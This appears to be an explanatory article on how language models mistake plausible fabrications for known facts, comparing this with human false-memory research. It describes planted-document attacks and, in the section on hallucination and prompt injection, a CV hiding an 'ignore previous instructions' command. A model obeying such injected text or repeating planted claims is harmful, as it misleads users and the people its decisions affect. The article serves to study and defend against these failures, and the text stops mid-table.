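# Plausible fabrications and false familiarity in language models

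## What is a sense of familiarity in a language model, and how can a fabrication exploit it?

False familiarity is a language model's tendency to treat something as known because it resembles things the model learned about, even though the model learned nothing about the thing itself. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models. The tendency matters most when a question contains a plausible fabrication, which is an invented name, term or claim that looks real.

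The "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" is a plausible fabrication from PhantomBench, a test set that Jung and Gonen (2026) built by recombining pieces of real names. Melbourne has real film festivals, and plenty of real events have names that end in "Short Film Festival". Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival was established. It would be wrong for the chatbot to answer that local horror directors founded it in 2009 and that it runs every October. The chatbot should instead say that it has no information about a festival of that name, and perhaps ask where the user came across it. The false answer would have the same grammar and assured tone as a true answer about a real festival, so a reader who did not already know better could not tell that it was false.

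Real replies can be messier than that. Jung and Gonen print several answers to a question about where the "Delta Air train crash", another invented event, happened. Google's Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B said that no well-documented event of that name appeared to exist, but then described a Delta plane supposedly grounded in 2017 by a train derailment near the Atlanta airport.

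Abstention means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. Jung and Gonen count five kinds of reply as abstention. A model can express uncertainty, suggest that the name is a mistake for another name, ask for more context, or guess the name's meaning from its parts. It can also decline to give a particular detail while still treating the thing as real, as in "the festival has no single founding date". This last kind of reply accepts the fabrication, so a model's abstention rate is not exactly the rate at which it detects fabrications.

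### Where an answer can come from

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights. The context is the text the model receives as input when it answers: the question, any earlier conversation, the operator's instructions and any documents supplied with them.

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents for each question and puts them into the context before the model answers. This gives the model more to read but doesn't change its weights. The prompt can be simple. In a template from *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), the retrieved text follows the words "Additional Information:", and the user's question comes after it.

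A chatbot without a search tool can check the name of the Melbourne festival only against its parametric knowledge. A chatbot with search might find no matching page and so abstain. Jung and Gonen doubt that search solves the problem. A chatbot can find some matches for a rare name and still invent an answer, search may work less well outside English, and privacy or security rules can forbid it in fields such as health and national security.

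### Familiarity as something to measure

Familiarity in a language model is a signal that the model is treating something as known, which researchers can measure in its behaviour or internal activity. In people, familiarity is a feeling, but using the word for a model does not imply that the model experiences anything.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use a behavioural signal. They put a question to a model and ask whether it can answer correctly, then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its reply. The score is

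P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2 scores 0.75. Psychologists call the corresponding human judgement a feeling of knowing: a judgement, made before answering, of whether one can answer correctly. Fu and colleagues add the word "functional" to keep subjective experience out of it. They also name the two ways the judgement can fail. An "illusion" is a yes followed by a wrong answer, and an "omission" is a no where the model's answer would have been right. Someone who plants a fabrication is after an illusion.

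In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) look for activity inside the network that is present for known names and absent for unknown ones. To classify the names, they ask the model for several facts about each person, film, city or song. A name counts as known if the model gets at least two facts right, and unknown if it gets all of them wrong. They discard the cases in between.

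Either kind of signal can rise even when the model learned nothing about the subject in training. For example, it might rise because a question repeats "Melbourne Screams" five times, or because the prompt includes a page about a festival by that name. This is context-induced familiarity, and much of the difficulty is in distinguishing it from familiarity that comes from training.

Researchers often evaluate a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, three real festival names might have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while two invented names score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each real name with each invented one gives six pairs. The real name scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so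 the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank real names above invented ones. If the real names had scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the invented ones 0.96 and 0.95, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a system that answers whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would still answer questions about both invented names.

### Three judgements in one answer

A model's statement that a festival "was established in 2009" can rest on three judgements, which the sentence doesn't distinguish. I put them in the first person for convenience, without implying that the model has an inner voice. "I recognise this" is about the name, and whether the model learned anything about the festival. "I know the fact asked for" is about the founding year. "I know where I got it" is about the source of the information, which could be training, a retrieved page or the user's own question. Psychologists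 call the human version of this last judgement source monitoring, and people make mistakes at it too.

It is easy to recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. Most people recognise the Cannes Film Festival but could not name its founding year. When Ferrando and colleagues sort names, they allow that a model may know an entity but miss the particular facts they ask about, or may correctly guess a fact about an entity it does not know.

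In practice, it is easy to confuse recognising a type of question with knowing its answer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model, before it works on a problem, to score from 0 to 1 whether it feels it knows the answer. One of the sample reasons in the prompt is "I recognize this type of problem". That is decent evidence that the model can solve a problem if a standard method works on it. But recognising a question as one about a festival's founding year is poor evidence that the model knows the year, because there is no method for working it out from the festival's name.

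The judgement about origin is the hardest to see from outside, since an answer can be correct and still misattribute its source. To score it, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, place a false fact in the prompt and check whether the answer follows the fact and whether it cites the prompt as the source. A model that writes "the provided facts say" correctly attributes the fact, while one that asserts it as its own knowledge does not. Sutradhar and Roger count a citation of the prompt as a failure, because they aim to make models act on false facts during safety tests. Someone who relies on a chatbot has the opposite interest, because they can see what to check if the answer is "According to the page you gave me, the festival began in 2009" but not if it is just "2009".

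### Four forms of fabrication

Fabrications differ in what the person who makes them controls. That person is usually called an "attacker", though someone who misremembers a name can have the same effect.

The simplest form is an invented name. Some invented names recombine familiar parts, like the Melbourne festival, "Melbourne Screams". Jung and Gonen make technical terms in a similar way, splicing "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and then replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) uses invented people, including a "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology". Other invented names are near misses, a small edit away from something famous. Ferrando and colleagues use "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". In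 all these cases the attacker controls only a few words of the question, and the risk is that the model treats the name as one it recognises. The right reply may differ, however. "Melbourne Screams" doesn't correspond to anything real, so the model should abstain outright, whereas "20 Angry Men" closely resembles a real title, so the helpful reply is to ask whether the user means *12 Angry Men*. If the model answers about *12 Angry Men* without mentioning the change, it gives true information about a film the user didn't name.

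An attacker can also attach a false claim to a real entity instead of imitating a name. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* gives the phrase "as first formalized in the 1887 Copenhagen Accords", which could follow the name of any established theory and give it a false history. The model correctly recognizes the theory, but the attack interferes with its judgment of whether it knows the fact asked for. If the model learned the theory's actual origin, the context contradicts its parametric knowledge. If it learned a good deal about the theory but nothing about its origin, it has no knowledge that contradicts the claim, and the familiar name makes the claim more believable. This seems the more dangerous case, since a check on whether the model knows the entity would pass.

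A false presupposition is harder to contradict than a claim because the question, which the attacker words, takes it for granted. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives the classic kind of example, "Who is the king of France now?", which presupposes that France has a king. France is rightly familiar to the model, but "I know the fact asked for" is again the judgment that is wrong, since there is no king to name. To answer well, the model has to reject the question.

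"When was it established?" presupposes that the Melbourne festival exists, while "Does it exist?" does not. A question that presupposes existence also bypasses the model's judgement of whether it recognises the name, because the wording treats existence as settled. Such presuppositions are so common that they are easy to miss. *What Makes a Good Query?* instructs a model to flag questions with a nontrivial presupposition, but to pass "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" because it assumes nothing "beyond existence of the book". That is sensible for a book known to exist, but an invented title exploits the same assumption. A system also cannot simply treat presuppositions as a warning sign. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* instructs its model that every question contains at least one, which may be true or false, so the system has to check them.

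The remaining form is the planted document. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers that have not been peer reviewed. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper explicitly stated that it was made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot still described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition".

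The attacker in such a case controls a text and how credible it appears. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she invented a university and a researcher because she expected them to add credibility, and posted about the disease on several sites for the same reason. She did not control what users would ask, which systems would pick up the pages, or what happened afterward. A peer-reviewed article later cited the invention as an emerging condition, which by her account made it look more real to the models.

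A planted document mainly corrupts the sense of "I know where I got it". If a system retrieves the page and the model repeats its content without attribution, a claim from one web page looks like the chatbot's general knowledge. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, describes a case in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain published a page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Retraining takes far longer than that, so the claim must have come in through retrieval. The claim was also a falsehood about a real person, which shows that the forms of fabrication can combine.

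If developers later train a model on the planted page, the model gains parametric knowledge of bixonimania, meaning that its weights store the page's claims. The model would then be accurate in saying "I recognise this", even though the claims are false. A familiarity signal is at most evidence that the model learned something about a name, not that what it learned was true.

### Hallucination and prompt injection

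All four forms can produce a hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent output that is factually inaccurate or lacks support from external evidence. The term describes the output, whatever caused it. A model can hallucinate without an attacker, for example by inventing a quotation from the judgment when someone asks a fair question about a real court case. A plausible fabrication, by contrast, is part of the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes entities that a model makes up from cases where false details in the prompt mislead it, and notes that users may supply such details inadvertently.

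Prompt injection also attacks a model's input, but it works by giving the model instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model treats this data as a command. If the applicant instead listed a doctorate from the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology, the CV would contain no command, and the model would do the job the recruiter gave it, but with false information.

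The difference affects which defences work. David C lists several ways to make injection harder, such as marking which parts of the prompt are data or training models to prioritise instructions over any text in the data that resembles one. Neither helps against the invented institute, because the model is already treating it as data. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the security project's 2026 list has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and misinformation. An attacker can combine these, for example by planting a page that contains both a false claim and a hidden instruction.

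## Why do people mistake familiarity for memory?

Someone who reads about bixonimania on a blog may remember the disease a month later but forget the blog, and conclude that a doctor mentioned it. The person has a real memory but assigns it to the wrong source. Psychologists explain such mistakes with the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993).

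### How people infer where a memory came from

Under the framework, memories carry no label of their source, so people infer it from whatever comes to mind, including places and times, sights and sounds, meaning and emotion, and traces of their own thinking. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it was on the radio. The inference is sensible, but it would be wrong if the person had overheard a television in the next room.

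Reality monitoring is the kind of source monitoring that distinguishes what one perceived from what one imagined. Memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sensations and setting, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. But a vivid daydream can leave more detail than a dull commute. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday example of deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. Someone who takes the same pill every morning can easily picture taking it, so being able to picture it is poor evidence of having taken it today.

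People also draw on what they know about the world. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* gives the example of someone who remembers a flying pig but can dismiss the memory because pigs can't fly. *Source memory for advertisements* describes a person who decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. They can guess this without any memory of reading the paper, and the guess works as long as newspapers print what people expect of them. It fails if the statement came from a left-wing guest column in a conservative paper.

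People mistake familiarity for memory because the feeling of familiarity can have several causes, and it comes without the details that would show which one is responsible. Psychologists distinguish familiarity, a general sense of having met something before, from recollection, which brings back details of an event. Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026), in *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, describe a traveller who has to decide whether a black suitcase at baggage claim is the one they checked in. Remembering a scratch on the handle would settle it, but familiarity would not, because any similar suitcase would seem familiar too.

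### False memories from lists of related words

The best-known laboratory demonstration is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, which is easiest to follow with a complete list. Gatti, Rinaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task*, gave Italian students twelve words to memorise, each on screen for a second and a half. In English, they are:

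*fast, snail, trend, dance, train, adagio, elderly, calm, delay, waltz, clear, tortoise*

All of them relate to "slow", though some of the links are looser in translation. "Slow" is the critical lure, the word the list suggests but doesn't contain. After ten such lists and a two-minute distraction, the students saw 80 words and judged whether each was old or new. The old words from this list were "fast", "dance", "elderly" and "waltz". The new words were "slow", two weakly related words ("peaceful" and "ant") and an unrelated one ("lemon"). A student who calls "slow" old has a false memory. The unrelated words help identify students who simply say "old" a lot.

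James Deese devised the method in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). In their first experiment, students heard six lists of twelve words and, after each list, wrote down the words they could remember. They included the critical lure for 40% of the lists. On a later recognition test, they called 84% of the lures old, compared with 86% of the words they had heard.

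The second experiment used 24 lists of fifteen words. Each student heard sixteen lists, and after each one either recalled the words or did arithmetic. False recall rose to 55%. On the later recognition test, students called 81% of the lures "old" for lists they had recalled and 72% for lists followed by arithmetic. For words they had heard, the figures were 79% and 65%. Students called only 16% of the lures "old" for lists they had not heard, so a general readiness to say "old" explains little of the effect.

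Roediger and McDermott also asked whether students remembered hearing each word or just knew it was on the list. For lists they had recalled, students claimed to remember hearing 58% of the lures, about the same as for the real words. Many of them therefore reported more than familiarity, since they believed they could recollect hearing words that were never on the list.

These rates are high partly because the lists are good at producing false memories. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and found large differences between them, with some misleading 60% or more of participants. In *Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm*, Cadavid, Beato and colleagues (2021) used shorter lists with weaker associations. Their 140 students called 37% of the lures old, against 63% of the studied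 words and about 10% of the unrelated ones. The effect varies in size but is well established. A review by Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, reports that four or five related words are enough to produce it, that it can last for weeks or months, and that it occurs in languages including Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

### Activation or gist?

The two main theories each combine a process that causes errors with a process that prevents them. According to the activation-monitoring framework, reading a list that includes "snail" and "tortoise" activates "slow" in memory, because activation spreads automatically between associated words. The person then has to work out why "slow" comes to mind so easily. This monitoring takes effort, and if it fails, the person concludes that "slow" was on the list.

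Fuzzy-trace theory instead holds that people store both a verbatim trace of an experience, which preserves the exact words and their setting, and a gist trace, which preserves the general meaning. "Slow" fits the gist of the list, so someone who relies on gist will accept it. Someone who still has the verbatim trace can reject it, but verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces.

Many findings fit both theories, including one from Gatti and colleagues, who gave their 64 students two further tests. The first estimated semantic memory, or knowledge of meanings, by measuring how much faster a student recognised a word after seeing a related one. The second estimated episodic memory, or memory for events, by measuring how well the student remembered an unrelated set of words. Students with stronger semantic memory had more false memories in the DRM task, and students with better episodic memory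 had fewer. The result is still useful because it suggests that knowing how things relate makes it harder to remember which of them one saw.

Activation-monitoring theory predicts that a lure is more tempting when the list words are more strongly associated with it, while fuzzy-trace theory predicts that a clear common theme matters more. Researchers estimate associative strength by asking people for the first word that comes to mind. If 7% of people answer "forest" when they hear "meadow", the strength is 0.07. Coane and colleagues report that no factor predicts false recall better than associative strength, and only one predicts false recognition better. Early experiments found more false memories for lists of associates than for lists of category members, such as fruits, but the lists of associates had stronger links to their lures. When other researchers matched the strengths, the difference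 disappeared. This result favours activation-monitoring, although some of the matched lists of associates also contained category members.

False memories from lists of similar-sounding words are harder to explain with fuzzy-trace theory. People who study words like "cap", "cut" and "bat" may falsely remember "cat", even though the list has no theme from which to extract a gist. The theory better explains the effects of delay. If gist outlasts verbatim detail, false memories should outlast true ones, and several studies have found that they do, though at least one has not.

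Neither theory easily explains why people also falsely recognise made-up words and abstract images, which have no established meanings or associations. Global matching models handle these cases by comparing a test item with every stored trace and adding up the features they share. A new item that shares a few features with many traces can then seem as familiar as an old item that matches one trace closely. Coane and colleagues conclude that no theory readily explains all the results.

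### An attempt at a single theory

Parks and colleagues try to unify research on similar lures by separating three processes. In false recollection, a person retrieves details that wrongly link the lure to the earlier event ("I saw *sleep*"). In false familiarity, the lure seems familiar enough to accept. In recollection rejection, the person remembers what they saw and uses it to reject the lure ("I saw *frog*, not *frogs*").

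The model gives the probability of calling a lure old as

P(old | lure) = R_f + (1 − R_f − R_r) × Φ(d′/2 − c).

R_f is the probability of false recollection, and R_r is the probability of recollection rejection. When neither occurs, the person relies on familiarity. d′ measures how much more familiar lures are than entirely new items, c is how strict the person is, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For a new item, the probability of an "old" response is Φ(−d′/2 − c).

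Suppose that false recollection occurs for 10% of lures and recollection rejection for 30%, with d′ = 1 and c = 0.5. The person will call 10% + 60% × 0.5 = 40% of lures old, and 16% of new items. If the person becomes stricter and c rises to 1, these rates fall to about 29% and 7%. The rate for lures cannot fall below 10%, because strictness only affects decisions based on familiarity. Being stricter also makes the person reject more of the items they did see.

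Parks and colleagues fitted the model to 20 sets of confidence ratings from 11 published studies, and it fitted them all closely. This is limited evidence for the model, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit a handful of points well, and the data were group averages that others had collected for different purposes. The better evidence is that the three processes change separately. Telling people to pay attention to whether a word was singular or plural mainly increased recollection rejection. Lures more strongly related to the list increased false recollection and false familiarity but left rejection unchanged. Older adults had more false recollection and less rejection than younger ones, but about the same false familiarity.

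The model also helps explain why accounts of DRM errors differ. Roediger and McDermott's students often claimed to remember hearing the lure. In a brain-imaging study that Parks and colleagues reanalysed, false recollection was close to zero, and familiarity explained the errors.

### Names, recombinations and repeated claims

In a DRM task, people judge whether a word was on a list. The false-fame experiments test a judgment closer to everyday knowledge, whether a name belongs to someone famous. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had students read aloud names such as Sebastian Weisdorf and Valerie Marsh. The students later judged the fame of these names along with new ones, some of which belonged to moderately famous people such as Christopher Wren and Minnie Pearl.

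In the second and third experiments, none of the names on the first list were famous, and the students knew this. Students who remembered reading a name there could therefore be sure it was not famous, while those who only found it familiar would be more likely to call it famous. Some students also had to listen for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits, either while they read the first list or while they judged fame. The table gives the percentage of names that students called famous.

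| Experiment and attention | Famous, new | Non-famous, new | Non-famous, read earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: full attention | 62% | 31% | 19% |
| Second: divided while reading | 49% | 17% | 27% |
| Third: full attention | 54% | 18% | 13% |
| Third: divided while judging | 49% | 14% | 28% |

Reading a name made students less likely to call it famous when they had full attention, but more likely when their attention was divided. The distraction hardly affected familiarity, but it stopped students from recollecting where the familiarity came from. In the third experiment, they had read the names without distraction, so the memories should have been available, but they didn't use them while they were distracted.

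Jacoby and colleagues excluded eleven students from that experiment because they missed too many of the digit sequences. The excluded students' judgements looked like those of people with full attention, so the result is limited to people who can stop checking their memory when they have something else to do. Jacoby himself apparently could not, since he kept trying to recognise the names and so couldn't do the listening task.

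People's existing beliefs also affect how they interpret familiarity. In a version of the task with a delay of one or two days, Mahzarin Banaji found that participants set a lower bar for calling a familiar name famous if it was a man's.

Recombined items make familiarity even less useful. In one kind of test, people study pairs of words and later try to tell the original pairs from rearranged ones. If someone has studied "river–candle" and "window–goat", both words in "river–goat" will be familiar. To reject the pair, they need to recollect that "river" went with "candle". Todd Jones and Larry Jacoby (2001) studied a similar error with compound words in *Feature and Conjunction Errors in Recognition Memory*. After reading "blackmail" and "jailbird", people sometimes say that they also read "blackbird". Both halves of "blackbird" are familiar, so people can tell that the combination is new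 only by remembering the whole words they read.

Repetition similarly makes whole claims seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on a seven-point scale, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating for repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7, whether or not they were true, while ratings of the other statements hardly changed. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

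Half a point is a small effect, and it doesn't mean that people believe whatever they hear three times. But knowledge protects people less than one might hope. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is a Scottish skirt.

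### What reduces the errors

Asking people about the source can help a great deal, because they often have the memory they need but don't look for it. Jacoby and colleagues describe a companion study in which people wrongly called names famous but could avoid the mistake when also asked directly whether they had read the name earlier.

The same approach can work on memories of whole events. In *Rich false memories can be reversed*, Oeberst and colleagues suggested events to participants over three interviews. Participants developed false memories of 27% of the events with mild suggestion and 56% with heavy suggestion. The interviewers then prompted them to think about where the memories might have come from, and told them that interviews can create false memories. The rates fell back to where they had been at the first interview, a large improvement, though some false memories remained.

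Warnings have a more mixed record in the DRM task. Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, told people about the illusion in advance, and Coane and colleagues conclude in their review that such warnings reduce the errors without eliminating them. But Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011), in *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, discuss reports that warnings have no effect. Timing probably explains some of the disagreement, because people can notice that "slow" is missing from the list, and remember that, only if they are warned before studying it.

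Warnings also require attention. *The corrective effects of warning on false memories in the DRM paradigm* found that dividing attention during study increased false recall among 77 young adults, and that an advance warning did not counteract the increase. The same pattern did not appear on a recognition test. People can also keep relying on information after it has been retracted. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning about this tendency reduced it but did not eliminate it.

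Making the original experience distinctive also helps, for example by showing pictures along with the words. Dodson, Koutstaal and Schacter, in *Escape from illusion*, review ways to reduce false memories during both learning and remembering, and distinctiveness can work at both points. It gives people more details to recollect. It also leads them to expect those details, so they can reject a merely familiar item because no picture comes to mind, as *The modality effect in false recognition* explains. Cadavid and colleagues give the example of rejecting one's favourite fruit because one would surely remember it if it had been on the list. Distinctive study reduces DRM errors but, according to Coane and colleagues, does not eliminate them either.

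Comparing lures may also help people reject them. Cadavid and colleagues built lists that each suggested three lures, such as "forest", "field" and "hill". Students who saw one lure per list on the test called 42% of the lures old, while students who saw all three called 32% old. Seeing several related words may make it easier to notice that a word seems familiar only because it is related to others. But most of the improvement came from lists with stronger associations, where the rate fell from 41% to 26%. With the weakest associations, it fell only from 42% to 37%, and a follow-up analysis found no reliable difference. Students may have needed to guess a list's theme before comparing lures helped much.

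### Predictions for anything that judges by familiarity

Researchers have since given some of these tasks to language models, but the predictions apply to any system that accepts things because they are familiar. Such a system should make more errors when new items closely resemble things it has encountered. New items that recombine familiar parts should be especially difficult if the system checks each part separately. Repeating a claim should make the system more likely to accept it, even if every repetition comes from the same unreliable source.

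More knowledge doesn't necessarily make a system less likely to mistake familiarity for memory. Gatti and colleagues' results suggest that a richer network of associations can make new but related items easier to mistake for remembered ones, unless memory for particular items also improves. A system with expert knowledge of a field might therefore reject a crude fabrication but accept one that fits the field's vocabulary.

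Raising the threshold for judging a name famous should reduce errors, but it also makes people miss more names that are famous. The distracted students in Jacoby and colleagues' second experiment were more cautious and recognised only 49% of the truly famous names, compared with 62% for the other students. They still mistook 27% of the names they had read earlier for famous ones. A threshold cannot separate famous names from recently read ones if both are equally familiar.

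Asking for the source should help only if the system has kept some record of the source and doesn't normally consult it. Otherwise, it can only guess from what seems plausible, as people do when they attribute a left-wing opinion to a left-wing newspaper. Checking for expected details is also limited, because a lack of details about a supposedly world-famous festival is good reason to doubt that it exists, but a system would also find none about a small festival that is real.

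## Do related or repeated words give language models false memories?

Experimenters can give a language model the DRM task with little change to the task, by putting the word lists in the context and asking whether certain words were on them. Models accept far fewer critical lures than people do, and several large models accept none. Models do much worse when asked about a new pair made of familiar words.

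### Lists of related words

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, showed six open models twelve lists in a single message, then asked about 168 words, one message at a time. The models answered "Z" if a word was on a list and "M" if it was not. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, so the researchers ran the test with 30 versions of the prompt. People accept about 70% of the critical lures for these lists.

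Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran a smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model studied eight lists of fifteen words and then judged 48 words: 24 from those lists, the eight critical lures, and sixteen words connected with lists it had not studied.

The last row of the table comes from Cao and colleagues, and the other rows come from de Langis and colleagues. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

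| Model | Critical lures accepted | Other unshown words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |

Gemma 2 9B showed the clearest DRM effect. It accepted a fifth of the lures and none of the other unshown words. Qwen2 7B accepted more lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it was bad at the task in general. The larger model in each family made almost no errors, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to the effect.

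Cao and colleagues seem to overstate GPT-4.1's result when they call it highly consistent with the human effect. With eight lures, a rate of 11.4% averages less than one lure per test, so a single lure that the model accepted on most runs could account for all of it. In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, students accepted more than 70% of the lures. Cao and colleagues also tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and neither accepted any lures.

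Another problem with published lists is that a model may already know the experiment. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In pilot runs, the model named the missing words of the classic lists. These lists have appeared in psychology papers for decades, so they were probably in its training data. A model that recognises a list can avoid falsely remembering the missing word even if its memory for the list is poor.

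Zou therefore built new lists from data on which words people associate with each other. The agent still accepted no lures in the 30 runs. This suggests that Opus 5.5 doesn't depend on knowing the lists, but it doesn't show whether the larger models in the earlier tests did.

### Recombined pairs

Suppose a model is told that the lamp is in the cellar and the drum is in the attic. The question "Is the lamp in the attic?" contains only familiar words, so the model has to detect that the lamp and the attic were not paired. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a large test of this kind, using invented names for the objects and locations so that prior knowledge of real ones could not help.

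Each name appeared in between 1 and 20 studied pairs, a number psychologists call its fan. There were seven fan levels, each with twenty objects and twenty locations. In each run, the model studied 980 pairs and then answered questions about those pairs and 980 recombined ones. Five runs with new names produced 9,800 answers.

When each name appeared in one studied pair, the model answered yes to 97.0% of studied pairs (hits) and 16.9% of recombined pairs (false alarms). When each name appeared in twenty, the hit rate barely changed, at 98.8%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 52.5%.

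Psychologists summarise such results with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Imagine one bell curve for the evidence that studied pairs produce and another for recombined pairs. d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, and at 0 the model cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. (In Parks and colleagues' model of human memory, the same symbol stands for the distance between lures and entirely new items.)

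With one studied pair per name, sensitivity (d′) was 1.881 − (−0.958), or about 2.84. With twenty, it was 2.257 − 0.063, or about 2.19. Sensitivity fell by less than a quarter even though false alarms tripled, because the model became more likely to answer yes in general, which also raised the hit rate slightly. Between one and twenty pairs, d′ rose at some points and fell at others.

The model's probabilities show the same pattern in more detail. Cao and colleagues took the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "old" to that of "new", so 0 means the two answers are equally likely. The average rose from 6.6 at the lowest fan to 8.3 at the highest for studied pairs, and from −4.7 to 0 for recombined pairs.

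A stricter cut-off would help, but no single cut-off works well for both high and low fans. The estimates here are rough and treat the scores as bell curves with the averages and spreads that Cao and colleagues report. At a fan of 20, raising the cut-off from 0 to 6 would reduce false alarms to about 18% and still accept about 92% of the studied pairs. At a fan of 1, the same cut-off would reject about 40% of the studied pairs. Setting a suitable cut-off would therefore require knowing how often each name had come up.

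Studied pairs produced stronger evidence as the fan increased. A well-known theory of memory predicts the opposite, because it holds that a name's associations compete for a fixed amount of activation. Global matching models fit the result better, since in them a recombined pair gains familiarity from every studied pair that shares one of its names.

People, too, make more of these errors at higher fans. In one study that Cao and colleagues cite, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, with no consistent change in hits. In another, false alarms rose from 3% to 7% as the fan went from 1 to 2, but hits also fell, from 98% to 90%.

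False alarms also increased as the test went on, from 12.7% of the recombined pairs among the first 280 questions to 64.9% among the last. All the questions stayed in the context, so later ones came after many that had used the same names in wrong combinations. The text had also become longer, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Either could matter in a long conversation about overlapping people and places.

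Twenty objects and twenty locations make only 400 pairs, and the model studied 400 pairs at the highest fan, so there should have been no unstudied pairs left to test. Either the recombined pairs mixed names from different levels, or the scoring counted some studied pairs as new, which would exaggerate the false alarms. However, false alarms start to increase at a fan of 3, where most possible pairs are unstudied, so this problem is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

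### Text that makes a model more confident

People usually ask chatbots for facts, such as when a festival began, and seldom ask whether a name appeared earlier in the conversation. With factual questions, the danger is that related text makes the model more confident that it knows the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by putting short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, after removing any text that contained the right answer. They measured the model's feeling of knowing on a scale from 0 to 1.

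| Text before the question | Average feeling of knowing | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

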